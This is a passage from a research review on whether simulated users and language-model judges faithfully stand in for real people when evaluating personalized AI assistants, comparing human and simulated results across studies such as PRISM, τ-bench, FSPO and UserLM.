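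In PRISM, demographics barely helped predict which AI answers people chose. If this holds more widely, most differences in these preferences are within demographic groups. If a simulator exaggerated differences between groups, much of the variation that a personalized method is supposed to find would then be an artifact of the simulator.

To test this directly, researchers need people from each group, including those whose preferences are unusual for their group, to compare AI answers. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find these dissenters. In the example at the start of this section, a researcher would have to recruit about 1,000 users at random to find 30 dissenters in the small group, but only 100 if they recruited from that group directly.

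## User studies of conversations and personalized replies

Opinion surveys don't record how people talk with a personalized assistant or judge its replies. PRISM-X compared people with simulated users on both, and the simulated users conversed quite differently from people. User studies like this are rare. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* reviews 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. All 31 papers report automated tests, 18 of them with synthetic user data, but only two also report studies with real users.

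The few studies that gave people and language models the same tasks reach different verdicts, partly because they measured different outcomes.

### Extracting facts about the user

Of these studies, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tests personalization most directly. Zhang and colleagues compared people and models at each of the three steps described in the first section: extracting facts about the user from past conversations, selecting the relevant ones, and using them in a reply.

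In the first step, Llama 3.3 70B extracted facts from the histories of 47 real WildChat users and 30 synthetic users from three benchmarks, including CUPID and PersonaLens. Three paid annotators read the conversations and judged whether each of the 1,983 facts made sense. They found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic.

Overgeneralizations made up 54% of the problems, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. Another 16% came from treating details of the task as facts about the user. For example, when someone asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. Because simulated histories make extraction easier, a test that uses them would understate how often a personalized assistant records false information about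 its user.

Real histories were not always more varied than synthetic ones. On a measure of how much the extracted facts differ between users, WildChat scored 0.656, while the synthetic benchmarks scored 0.649 to 0.706. Many WildChat users only ask about coding. A subset of 5,000 WildChat users scored higher (0.737), but the team selected them partly for their diversity, so they don't represent real users in general. WildChat also identifies users only by IP address, so some "users" may be several people sharing a connection.

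### Choosing which facts matter

In the second step, annotators and five language models looked at nearly 4,000 pairs, each containing a new prompt and a fact about a user, and decided whether the fact should affect the reply. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, whereas the models marked 40% to 60%. Of the facts that a typical model marked as relevant, more than 60% were rejected by most annotators. The annotators could see the models' votes, which would tend to pull their answers toward the models', so the true disagreement may be larger.

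Some of the disagreement could come from the instructions, which were to answer yes if the fact would change the reply in any way, including its tone or examples. The models seem to have applied this literally, while people apparently answered yes only when the fact would matter more. For example, when the prompt asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, the small model Qwen3-4B counted the user's creativity as relevant because the reply could mention how composers use modes.

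The models agreed with one another more (an average kappa of 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), and much more than the models agreed with the annotators (0.30). A researcher who took the common precaution, described earlier, of checking one model's selections against another's would therefore have found good agreement and missed the models' lower agreement with the annotators.

### Judging the reply

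In the last step, the five models each wrote generic replies and replies that used the facts that most annotators considered relevant. The annotators and the models then rated their preference between the two versions from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one), separately for each fact.

People judged 54.6% of the personalized replies to be equal to or worse than the generic ones, though the average rating was slightly above the neutral value of 3. Personalized replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than generic ones, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 did worse.

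| Judge | Average rating (3 is neutral) | Rank correlation with people's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

All five model judges overrated personalization. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings had the highest rank correlation with people's ratings but were also the most inflated. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would leave it unchanged. A benchmark that used this judge would rank personalized replies about as well as one that used any of the other four, but it would greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

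The three annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325 on average. A similar fourth annotator's ratings would have correlated with the average of the three at about 0.44. A correlation of 0.376 therefore means that the best model judges were not much worse than another person at ranking replies. The study provides stronger evidence that the model judges are too generous.

The annotators also judged on behalf of strangers, as the crowd workers in PERSONA did. They had not written the WildChat conversations, and the new prompts came from a separate dataset. The actual user knows whether a fact is true, and might welcome a detail that an outsider considers irrelevant or dislike a reminder that an outsider considers harmless. The study therefore tests whether model judges agree with human outsiders, not whether they agree with the actual user. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge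 that, ideally, the person receiving the reply would judge it.

### Why some judges reward visible personalization

The ratings are inflated partly because some judges reward replies for mentioning facts about the user. A reply can open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then give the same explanation anyone would get. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify the replies that explicitly mentioned a user fact, then compared each judge's ratings of replies with and without such mentions.

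People rated replies with and without mentions almost equally, with a difference of 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 came close to this, rating replies with mentions 0.07 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Several open-weight models (those anyone can download) rated replies with mentions higher.

This is likely because mentions are easy to verify. The judge has a list of facts about the user in its prompt and can check whether the reply refers to one. Deciding whether an explanation has the right depth for this person is harder, because the judge would have to predict how the person would react to it.

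Judges also seem to reward their own writing habits. The more often a model mentioned user facts when writing replies, the more it rewarded mentions when judging (a rank correlation of 0.90). Claude, the only judge that clearly penalized mentions, included them in 5% of its own replies. This correlation is based on only five models, and replies with mentions may differ from the others in other ways. But if the biases are real, the choice of judge could decide the result of a benchmark. Some judges would score a method that mentions the user's interests above one that adapts without mentioning them, and Claude would score it below, even if users liked both equally.

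### When people judge results made for them

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* partly addresses the limits of third-party raters by having people judge output tailored to them. Its 21 participants used a research tool that infers a profile from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor a report to them, and writes the report. They were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports, but their interviews revealed nine kinds of flaw that the automated tests had missed, including profiles that overstated the user's expertise and suggestions that strayed from the question.

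An earlier trial of the tool with five computer science students hints at the same bias toward visible personalization. The students liked personalized and generic suggestions about equally often, around 60% of the time. Language-model judges that saw a synthetic user's profile picked the personalized suggestions in 91% to 95% of comparisons. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the students assessed suggestions individually and the judges chose between sets. But a judge that sees the profile can easily identify which suggestions match it, and may pick them for that reason rather than for their usefulness. All five students did prefer the personalized final report to a generic one.

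In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two personalization methods on both simulated and real users. An assistant summarized short articles, and the user edited each summary to suit an assigned audience, such as children watching television. One method showed the assistant the user's last five edits, and the other kept a running list of preferences inferred from the edits.

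When GPT-4o played the user, it changed less of the next summary after a single edit with either method than with an unpersonalized assistant. With people, only the method with the running list improved between the first summary and the last. Gröner and Chiou doubt even this improvement, because the eight people in that group showed signs of fatigue and appeared to just cut sentences. Tired people edit less, and less editing improves the personalization score.

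GPT-4o does not get tired, and its editing also differed from people's in other ways. For example, its summaries for children were nearly twice as long. The study is too small to establish that the methods fail with people, since only 30 of the 76 recruits remained after dropouts and exclusions. Participants also wrote for an assigned audience, so the methods were learning how people interpret a role as much as what they personally prefer.

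### Simulated customers and real customers

Two larger studies used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests. A simulated customer follows written instructions about what to ask for, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The benchmark then automatically checks whether the agent made the right changes in the store's database and, where the task requires it, gave the customer the right information.

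In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 9-point difference between two agents could therefore come entirely from testing them with different simulators.

People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks, with the same agent. The next table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level of task difficulty.

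| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate differed by a statistically significant amount between American dialects, but not between countries. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with calibration errors of 11.7 for SAE and 20.3 for AAVE. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over (52% for SAE and 33% for AAVE), although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. The team recruited only White speakers of SAE and only Black speakers of AAVE, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences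 between the groups.

Some calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the agent's success rate in only five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so its true success rate on some of the tasks labeled 0% was probably higher. This may partly explain why, on the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 31% of the time with Americans and 0% with simulated customers. It doesn't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

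Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who relied on the simulation might work on the agent's mistakes but neglect its ability to cope with a customer who misunderstands or leaves something out.

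Adding a typical name and a city to the simulator's prompt to indicate where the customer came from did not reliably reduce the calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 points for Kenya, and barely changed for Nigeria.

Although the agent in this study was not personalized and every customer had an assigned goal, the findings matter for methods that adapt to how someone communicates. If the agent already understands the simulated customers well, such a method has little left to improve in the simulation, even when it would help real users whom the agent serves badly.

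### More capable models as simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States on 165 airline and retail tasks. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures of its similarity to people. Four measures compare the customer's communication style and how the customer provides information, asks for clarification, and reacts to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

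More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. OpenAI's GPT series was an exception, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Four models trained for user simulation or humanlike behavior scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The study did not include the strongest models available today, so the pattern might not hold for them.

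One possible reason is that developers train models to be clear, complete and cooperative, which customers often aren't. About 29% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also tended to give details only when the agent asked for them. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a similar difference in ordinary chats. GPT-5 tried to reconstruct the last user message in WildChat conversations, and an automated judge found its versions less like a user's writing than the originals. The largest gap was in how the messages paced information.

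Cooperative customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. To make a GPT-5 mini simulator behave more like a person, Zhou and colleagues told it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

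The overall score depends heavily on style, which may matter little for some purposes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but its calibration error for task success was as low as the error between different groups of people. A researcher who only wants to estimate an agent's success rate might reasonably choose it over a simulator that sounds more human.

Neither τ-bench study had people test several agents, so neither shows whether simulated customers would rank agents correctly. The behavioral measures compare simulated customers with people as a group, so they don't test individual validity.

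### When profiles helped

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models using 909 conversations with 107 people. The models either tutored the users in mathematics or helped them write a document, and the users rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the users, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the simulated conversations.

Without a profile, the simulator wrote long, polite messages. In tutoring, its messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people's. Dou and colleagues then added profiles describing the user's knowledge, preferences, writing style or way of interacting. For tutoring, the most useful profile covered only how the person interacted, such as how thoroughly they answered questions. For writing, the full profile worked best.

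The next table shows the rank correlations between human and simulated ratings with and without these profiles. The middle row uses averages for 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type.

| Ratings compared | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, with profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
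| 27 group averages | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistant averages | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The paper's main claim, that profile-based simulators track human ratings well, depends on the middle row. In tutoring, the simulator ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did, even without a profile. In writing, its ranking matched people's poorly even with a profile, but people rated seven of the nine assistants nearly equally (8.45 to 8.82), so there was little difference to detect. The simulator therefore had good aggregate validity where the assistants clearly differed in quality.

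The profiles also contained information that would not be available for a new user. GPT-4o extracted each profile, including how well the person understood each concept, from the same conversation it then simulated. An ordinary personalization test would have to use earlier conversations to predict how the user behaves in a new one.

Even with this advantage, the simulations predicted the ratings of single conversations only weakly. When two people worked on the same math problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of cases, which limits how well any simulator could predict them. Some of that variation may reflect personal taste, but some comes from chance differences between conversations and from people using the scale differently. The automated rater also scored every conversation by general criteria instead of playing the user, so the study did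 not test whether a simulated user can report a particular person's preferences.

### Why the verdicts differ

These studies asked simulators to reproduce task success, conversation ratings, and choices between personalized and generic replies. For task success in τ-bench, the goal is in the written instructions, and the automatic check needs no information about the customer's tastes. Ratings also reflect how the conversation went, but people share many standards for judging that, such as disliking a tutor who makes mistakes. A choice between a personalized reply and a generic one of similar quality depends much more on the individual, and simulators usually lack the relevant information about that person.

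Even when all the customers are human, their judgments of whether a task succeeded can disagree with τ-bench's automatic check. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and failed or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. People may not notice that an agent changed the wrong item, and the check may reject an acceptable solution. A simulator that predicts one of these outcomes well could therefore still predict the other poorly.

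Averaged ratings reflect personal preferences even less than single ratings do. Suppose a rating is the sum of the assistant's general quality, its fit with the user, and chance, and that these three are independent and have equal variance. A simulator that predicts ratings from general quality alone would correlate with single ratings at √(1/3), or about 0.58. If each assistant's ratings are averaged over 16 users, most of the variation in fit and chance cancels out, and the correlation rises to √(1/(1 + 2/16)), or about 0.94. The simulator would look excellent despite using no information about individual users. A good personalized assistant improves the fit for every user, so its average rating from real people would rise, but its rating from this simulator would not.

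## Whether results carry over to real users and whether better simulators help

A method can learn from unrealistic simulated users and still help real people. Similarly, robots trained in crude simulations can work in real rooms if the simulations vary enough. In personalized alignment, two research teams trained methods on simulated preferences, and in both studies human judges preferred the personalized replies to a generic model's.

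### Methods trained on simulated users and tried on people

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) introduced few-shot preference optimization. The language model reads several of a user's past choices and a new question, and is trained to favor the answer that user would choose. Because the training data covers many users with different tastes, the model learns to adapt to a new user from a handful of choices.

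Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences about reviews, explanations for different levels of education, and answers to general questions. For the general questions, a language model wrote 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and location. To vary the answers, the team had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each one. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend YouTube videos and another a cooking class. To keep the personas consistent, GPT-4o checked whether a persona's description settled each choice. If it didn't, GPT-4o chose at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time.

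This step reduced the average entropy of a persona's choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly equivalent to going from picking the same answer 66% of the time to picking it 97% of the time. The finished personas are therefore probably much more consistent than people, who repeated 68% of their choices in the small retest described earlier.

The human study had 50 participants, recruited through Prolific. Each chose between answers to nine questions, and the model used those choices to personalize its answers to 11 more. Participants preferred the personalized answers 68.2% of the time over those of the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 72.3% of the time over those of a model that had learned to imitate the synthetic answers without personalization. The team kept the answers similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so those features can't explain the result.

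Shenfeld and colleagues used much simpler simulated users to train reward factorization, which treats each person's preferences as a mixture of shared base rewards. The method learned its base rewards from only 84 of these users, who each had two traits (such as a preference for concise answers) and made 100 choices. Then 28 volunteers each made 15 choices, which set their personal coefficients, and judged 15 more pairs of answers. The 67% win rate over GPT-4o mentioned in the first section comes from this study (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

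*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach, training on real preferences and testing with a simulated judge. In its method, PLUS, one model writes a short summary of a user's preferences and a reward model uses it to predict the user's choices. The two models train together, so the first learns to write summaries that improve the predictions. After training PLUS on the choices of 1,000 PRISM participants, the team gave GPT-4o summaries of 308 other participants' preferences. A reward model judged the personalized replies better than GPT-4o's default replies 72% of the time, but no participant saw the replies.

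| Method | Source of training preferences | Win rate over a generic model, judged by people | Win rate over a generic model, judged by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO, by Singh and colleagues | 1,500 personas | 68.2% (50 people) | 82.6% |
| Reward factorization, by Shenfeld and colleagues | 84 simulated users | 67% (28 people) | 83% to 85% |
| PLUS, by Nam and colleagues | 1,000 PRISM participants | not measured | 72% |

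For both FSPO and reward factorization, the personalized method won with simulated users and with real people, but its margin above a 50% win rate was nearly twice as large in simulation. Some of the difference may come from human inconsistency, which brings any win rate closer to 50%. The simulated judges also had the advantage of reading the same kind of clean, complete persona that was used to generate the training data.

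### What a pooled baseline would add

Neither human study compared the personalized method with pooled training on the same preferences, so some or all of the gain could have come from learning what most people like. FSPO's simulated results suggest that this is a serious possibility, since a pooled model beat the base model 72.4% of the time, a higher win rate than FSPO achieved with people. The two win rates come from different judges, so they don't establish that pooled training is as good as FSPO, but the simulated result shows that a model can beat a generic one about 70% of the time without any information about the user.

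If the simulated judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, their preferences imply that FSPO would beat the pooled model about 64% of the time. There is no human figure for this comparison. The other baseline in the human study was trained to imitate synthetic answers and had not learned which of them users preferred.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a stronger generic baseline, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on human preferences. But their volunteers may still have shared tastes that GPT-4o's default answers didn't satisfy. A simple check would be to show each volunteer some replies personalized for a different volunteer. If people liked those as much as the replies personalized for them, the method would have learned a shared taste.

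When people did compare a personalized model with a pooled one, in PRISM-X, they preferred the personalized model only 51% of the time.

Recorded choices allow the same comparison without a new human study. Singh and colleagues report that FSPO correctly predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. This would be strong evidence for personalization, but the paper's description is brief and leaves unclear whether the model had trained on synthetic preferences or on PRISM itself. The advantage is also much larger than the one Nam and colleagues found in the same dataset:

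| Users whose choices the models predicted | Pooled reward model | PLUS |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users with one of two priorities | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Artificial users with combinations of four priorities | 53.5% | 62.1% |
| PRISM participants included in training | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| PRISM participants not included in training | 62.9% | 59.7% |

PLUS gained about 9 to 11 points with artificial users and 3 points with real people it had trained on, but lost 3 points with new people. The PRISM test used about 1,000 choices, so a 3-point difference could be due to chance. The artificial users were a favorable test because the dataset left out answers they all agreed on, whereas real users agree on many answers.

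The new participants' choices also cast doubt on the 72% win rate. The reward model that scored those replies took as input how much each participant said they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity. It predicted new participants' choices 62.3% of the time, about the same as the pooled model, so its scores can't establish that the replies suited individual participants.

### Why useful training data can make a bad test

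Training data and test data have different requirements. To train reward factorization, simulated users have to reveal the ways in which people's preferences can differ, but not in realistic proportions, because each real user's own choices later determine their coefficients. Kang's theorem about diverse populations likewise requires users to cover every relevant direction of preference but not to match a real population.

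Suppose half of the simulated users like long answers and half like short ones, while 90% of real users like long answers and 10% like short ones. A method could learn from the simulated users to recognize a preference about length, and then serve both kinds of real user perfectly. A pooled model that always gives long answers would satisfy 50% of the simulated users and 90% of the real ones, so personalization would appear to gain 50 points in the simulated test, but the true gain would be 10.

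When real users prefer responses from FSPO or reward factorization, that is therefore evidence that the method and its training data work, but not that the gain is as large as in the simulated test. It is only weak evidence that the simulation would rank several methods correctly, because people compared so few of them. In one case, the simulated and human results conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues found that simulated PRISM users preferred replies written with the participant's own instructions in the prompt to unpersonalized replies 61.9% of the time, but in PRISM-X, real participants preferred the base model to the prompted one. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the simulated users might not be the cause of the conflict.

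Simulated training data can leave out preferences that matter to real people, and a test with the same simulated users can't reveal the omission. Simulated users who choose consistently also make individual preferences easier to estimate. Fifteen choices from an inconsistent person leave much more uncertainty about their preferences than 15 from a persona with two fixed traits. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier reward factorization for treating a user's estimated coefficients as exact.

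### Simulators that learn from real messages

Another response to the problems with simulated users is to build better ones from human data. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained user language models on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Given a general goal and the conversation so far, these models learn to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, or to end the conversation.

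The next table compares the larger of the two models, UserLM-8b, with people and with GPT-4o playing a user.

| Measure | People | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary across opening messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Accuracy at ending the conversation when the person did (F1 score, out of 100) | not applicable | 63.5 | 1.4 |

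These are large improvements in distributional validity for the way users write. The choice of simulator also affected the assistant's success rate on math and coding tasks, which was 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements of its own. Real users might also add requirements, but the additions could instead come from a small model's failure to stay on task.

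User language models imitate a broad audience rather than particular people. Naous and colleagues leave personalized versions to future research and suggest that their models could be a starting point.

Training doesn't remove every difference in how simulators and real users converse either. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users sent an average of 4.3 messages per conversation. A prompted simulator with a persona and a goal sent 7.9, and a trained one sent 6.0. An instruction limiting conversation length brought another prompted simulator down to 4.5, closer to the real average than the trained one. But real users' longest message in a conversation averaged 252 words, compared with 160 for that prompted simulator and 172 for the trained one. The prompted simulator nearly matched the number of messages but didn't reproduce the occasional very long one, which might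 matter for an assistant that has to handle pasted documents.

### Simulating what a person means

A simulator can copy a user's style without capturing their opinions. *HumanLM* gives the example of a model that learns someone's fondness for emojis but misses the main points of their reply. HumanLM therefore learns to infer the user's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and communication style before it writes a reply. During training, a judge model compares these inferences with the person's real reply and rewards the ones that fit.

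The training data came from public sources, including news comments, book reviews and chats with AI assistants. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 for how well its replies matched the real person's points, compared with 9.5 for its untrained base model and 10.4 for the best alternative training method. The improvement was smallest for chats with AI assistants, where HumanLM scored 6.1 and the best alternative 5.8. UserLM-8b scored only 2.5 on those chats, below HumanLM's untrained base model (3.9). This suggests that realistic wording does not guarantee realistic content, although the comparison is imperfect because the two simulators started from different language models.

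In a further test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then rated how closely the replies of three simulators resembled their own. HumanLM won 41.4% of these comparisons, and 55.9% of participants called its reply "mostly similar" or "nearly identical", compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. Ratings by the people being simulated are a better check of individual validity than ratings by strangers.

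Some of that similarity could come from opinions that most people share. If someone posts about a cruel relative, many readers will express sympathy. Showing participants one another's replies would reveal how similar two people's replies usually are, and whether the simulator's replies come closer. The test also concerned what people write about a post, and someone whose comment closely matches their simulated counterpart's could still prefer a different AI answer.

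### Profiles taken from real conversations

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) improved the persona prompt without training a new model. They used GPT-4o to turn WildChat conversations into 7,275 profiles. Each profile contains instructions about how the user writes, with examples from that user's messages. One instruction is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and the examples show how often and in what way the user does this.

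In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o simulated 600 real conversations, and another instance of GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one on five qualities. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. But both figures include technical knowledge, on which the simulator matched the real user 93% of the time even without a profile. Across the other four qualities, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%. Writing style was the hardest to reproduce, with a match rate of 26.2%.

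The test was also easier than predicting how someone will behave in a new conversation, because many profiles drew on the same conversation the simulator had to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues removed examples taken from that conversation but kept instructions based on it. Only 70 of the 600 cases used a profile built entirely from other conversations. The gain in individual validity could be smaller in an ordinary personalization test, where the profile has to come from earlier conversations.

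The team then assigned profiles at random to simulated customers in τ-bench. The agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks, but the effect varied widely between simulator models, from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 15.5 on retail tasks. No people took part, so the results can't show which simulator was most realistic. The simulations did reveal plausible failures, such as an agent canceling too many reservations because a terse customer had left out details.

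Work on these simulators mainly measures how users communicate. For example, a judge prompt in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instructs the judge to score how the user behaves, not what they ask for, such as by penalizing polished writing when the real user is terse. A simulator could score perfectly on such a measure and still choose the wrong answer on the user's behalf.

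### Building a realistic population

A set of simulated users can misrepresent a population even if each simulation is faithful to an individual. RealUserSim, for example, has 1,385 profiles of users under 25 but only 38 of users aged 55 or over. One solution is population-matched persona generation, in which researchers select, weight or write personas so that their attributes have the same distribution as in a real population.

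Matching can't make up for people who are missing from the data. If 30% of the target population is 55 or over, the 38 profiles in that age group would determine 30% of the result, even though an estimate from so few profiles is very uncertain. Some of the ages may also be wrong. When Zhu and colleagues checked the ages their system had inferred from conversations, 30 of 54 were correct.

Matching simulated users to the real population on the wrong attributes doesn't help much either. The personas in PERSONA already resembled the US census, and in the SCOPE survey, demographics explained very little of how similarly people answered. For personalized alignment, matching on preferences between AI answers would make more sense, for instance by giving the simulated population the same share of people who like long answers. This would require a representative sample of human choices, and it still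 would not ensure individual validity.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) converts conversations into compact numerical representations of users, then decodes these into instructions for a simulator. It can also sample new representations from the distribution it has learned, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of profiles. This could fill gaps between the users in the data, but a distribution learned from young, educated chatbot users would still provide little information about older people.

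Researchers also have to decide how to compare simulated and real populations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tries three representations: the whole conversation, the user's messages alone, and descriptions of the user's behavior. The scores differ considerably between them. Researchers who claim to have narrowed the gap should therefore specify which aspects of behavior they measured, because simulated users could become more realistic in their wording but not in their preferences.

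### Whether newer models will solve the problem

Many of the simulators in these studies use GPT-4o or small open models, so their errors might disappear with better models. But predicting a person's choice requires recognizing both which answer most people would prefer and when that person would disagree, and these two abilities may not improve together.

Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 to predict the choices of 308 PRISM participants who were not in PLUS's training data, first without any information about the participant and then with a PLUS summary.

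| Judge | No information about the person | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

GPT-4.1 did much better than GPT-4o without any information about the person, but adding the summary didn't improve it. Perhaps the summaries helped GPT-4o mostly by describing what people in general like, which GPT-4.1 could already predict without them. The published example summaries fit this explanation, since they repeatedly describe users who want detailed, balanced or factual answers. On other conversations, with participants who were in the training data, summaries improved GPT-4.1 by about 3 points, so they may have contained some individual information. A simulator that improved only at recognizing generally good answers would not be better at comparing a personalized model with a pooled one.

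More capable models have not reliably simulated conversations better, as the study of 31 simulated customers found. Naous and colleagues found that size helps when a model is trained on users' messages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people wrote. On PRISM, Llama's 8-billion-parameter assistant scored 36.3, while a 1-billion-parameter assistant scored 20.8. Of the user language models, which were trained on users' messages, the larger scored 7.4 and the smaller 10.3. Larger models may therefore make better simulators if developers train them to imitate people instead of assistants.

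*UXBench Pro* (2026) tested 12 language models as simulators, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Giving a simulator examples of the user's real messages brought its conversations closer in meaning to the real ones for 11 of the 12 models, but did not consistently make its feedback to the assistant more realistic. The best model also depended on the measure. Hunyuan-3 best matched users' style, while Claude Opus 4.8 best matched how often they repeated themselves. GPT-5.2 repeated itself far more than real users did. Stronger models released since then might do better, but these results give no reason to assume that improving a simulator on one measure will improve it on the others.

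In the survey simulations by Park and colleagues, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 brought no clear improvement in accuracy from interviews.

Even a perfect model would make some errors, because a person's profile may contain no evidence about the preference being predicted. The model then has to sacrifice either accuracy or variety, as in the first section's example of 100 users. Only more information about the person can improve both, and the most relevant is probably their own choices between AI answers.

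Researchers could test newer models without repeating the human half of PRISM-X by having each model rank the recorded conversations with and without the persona prompt. If a model became equally accurate in both conditions, its general judgment would have improved. A larger improvement with the persona prompt would mean the model was getting better at predicting individuals.

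## Which claims a simulated test can support

How strongly a simulated result supports a claim depends on the claim. For example, the same benchmark score can be good evidence that a personalized model follows instructions but almost no evidence that it serves people whom other models neglect.

| Claim | Validity it needs | Support from a simulated test alone | Human data that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
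| The software works and follows a stated preference | None of the three, but the judge must recognize whether a reply follows the preference | Good | Outside raters check a sample of the judge's verdicts |
| One method beats another by a wide margin on average | Aggregate | Moderate for the direction of the lead, weak for its size | People rank methods of the same kinds, and simulated users reproduce the ranking |
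| Personalized training beats pooled training | Aggregate for this comparison, which requires a realistic spread of preferences | Weak | The same people judge both models blind, after both have trained on the same preferences |
| The method fits individuals | Individual | Very weak | People judge replies adapted to them, on new prompts, and repeat some of their judgments |
| The method serves diverse users or minorities | Distributional, within groups as well as overall, and individual for dissenters | Very weak | Enough members of each group judge the replies, including people who disagree with most of their group |

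Invented users, like those in RealPref, are suitable for testing whether an assistant follows a stated preference, because the result doesn't depend on how real people behave. If a profile says that the user is vegetarian and the assistant recommends a steakhouse, the assistant has failed, whoever the user is. But an assistant can follow a preference without pleasing the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, people judged more than half of the personalized replies to be no better than generic ones.

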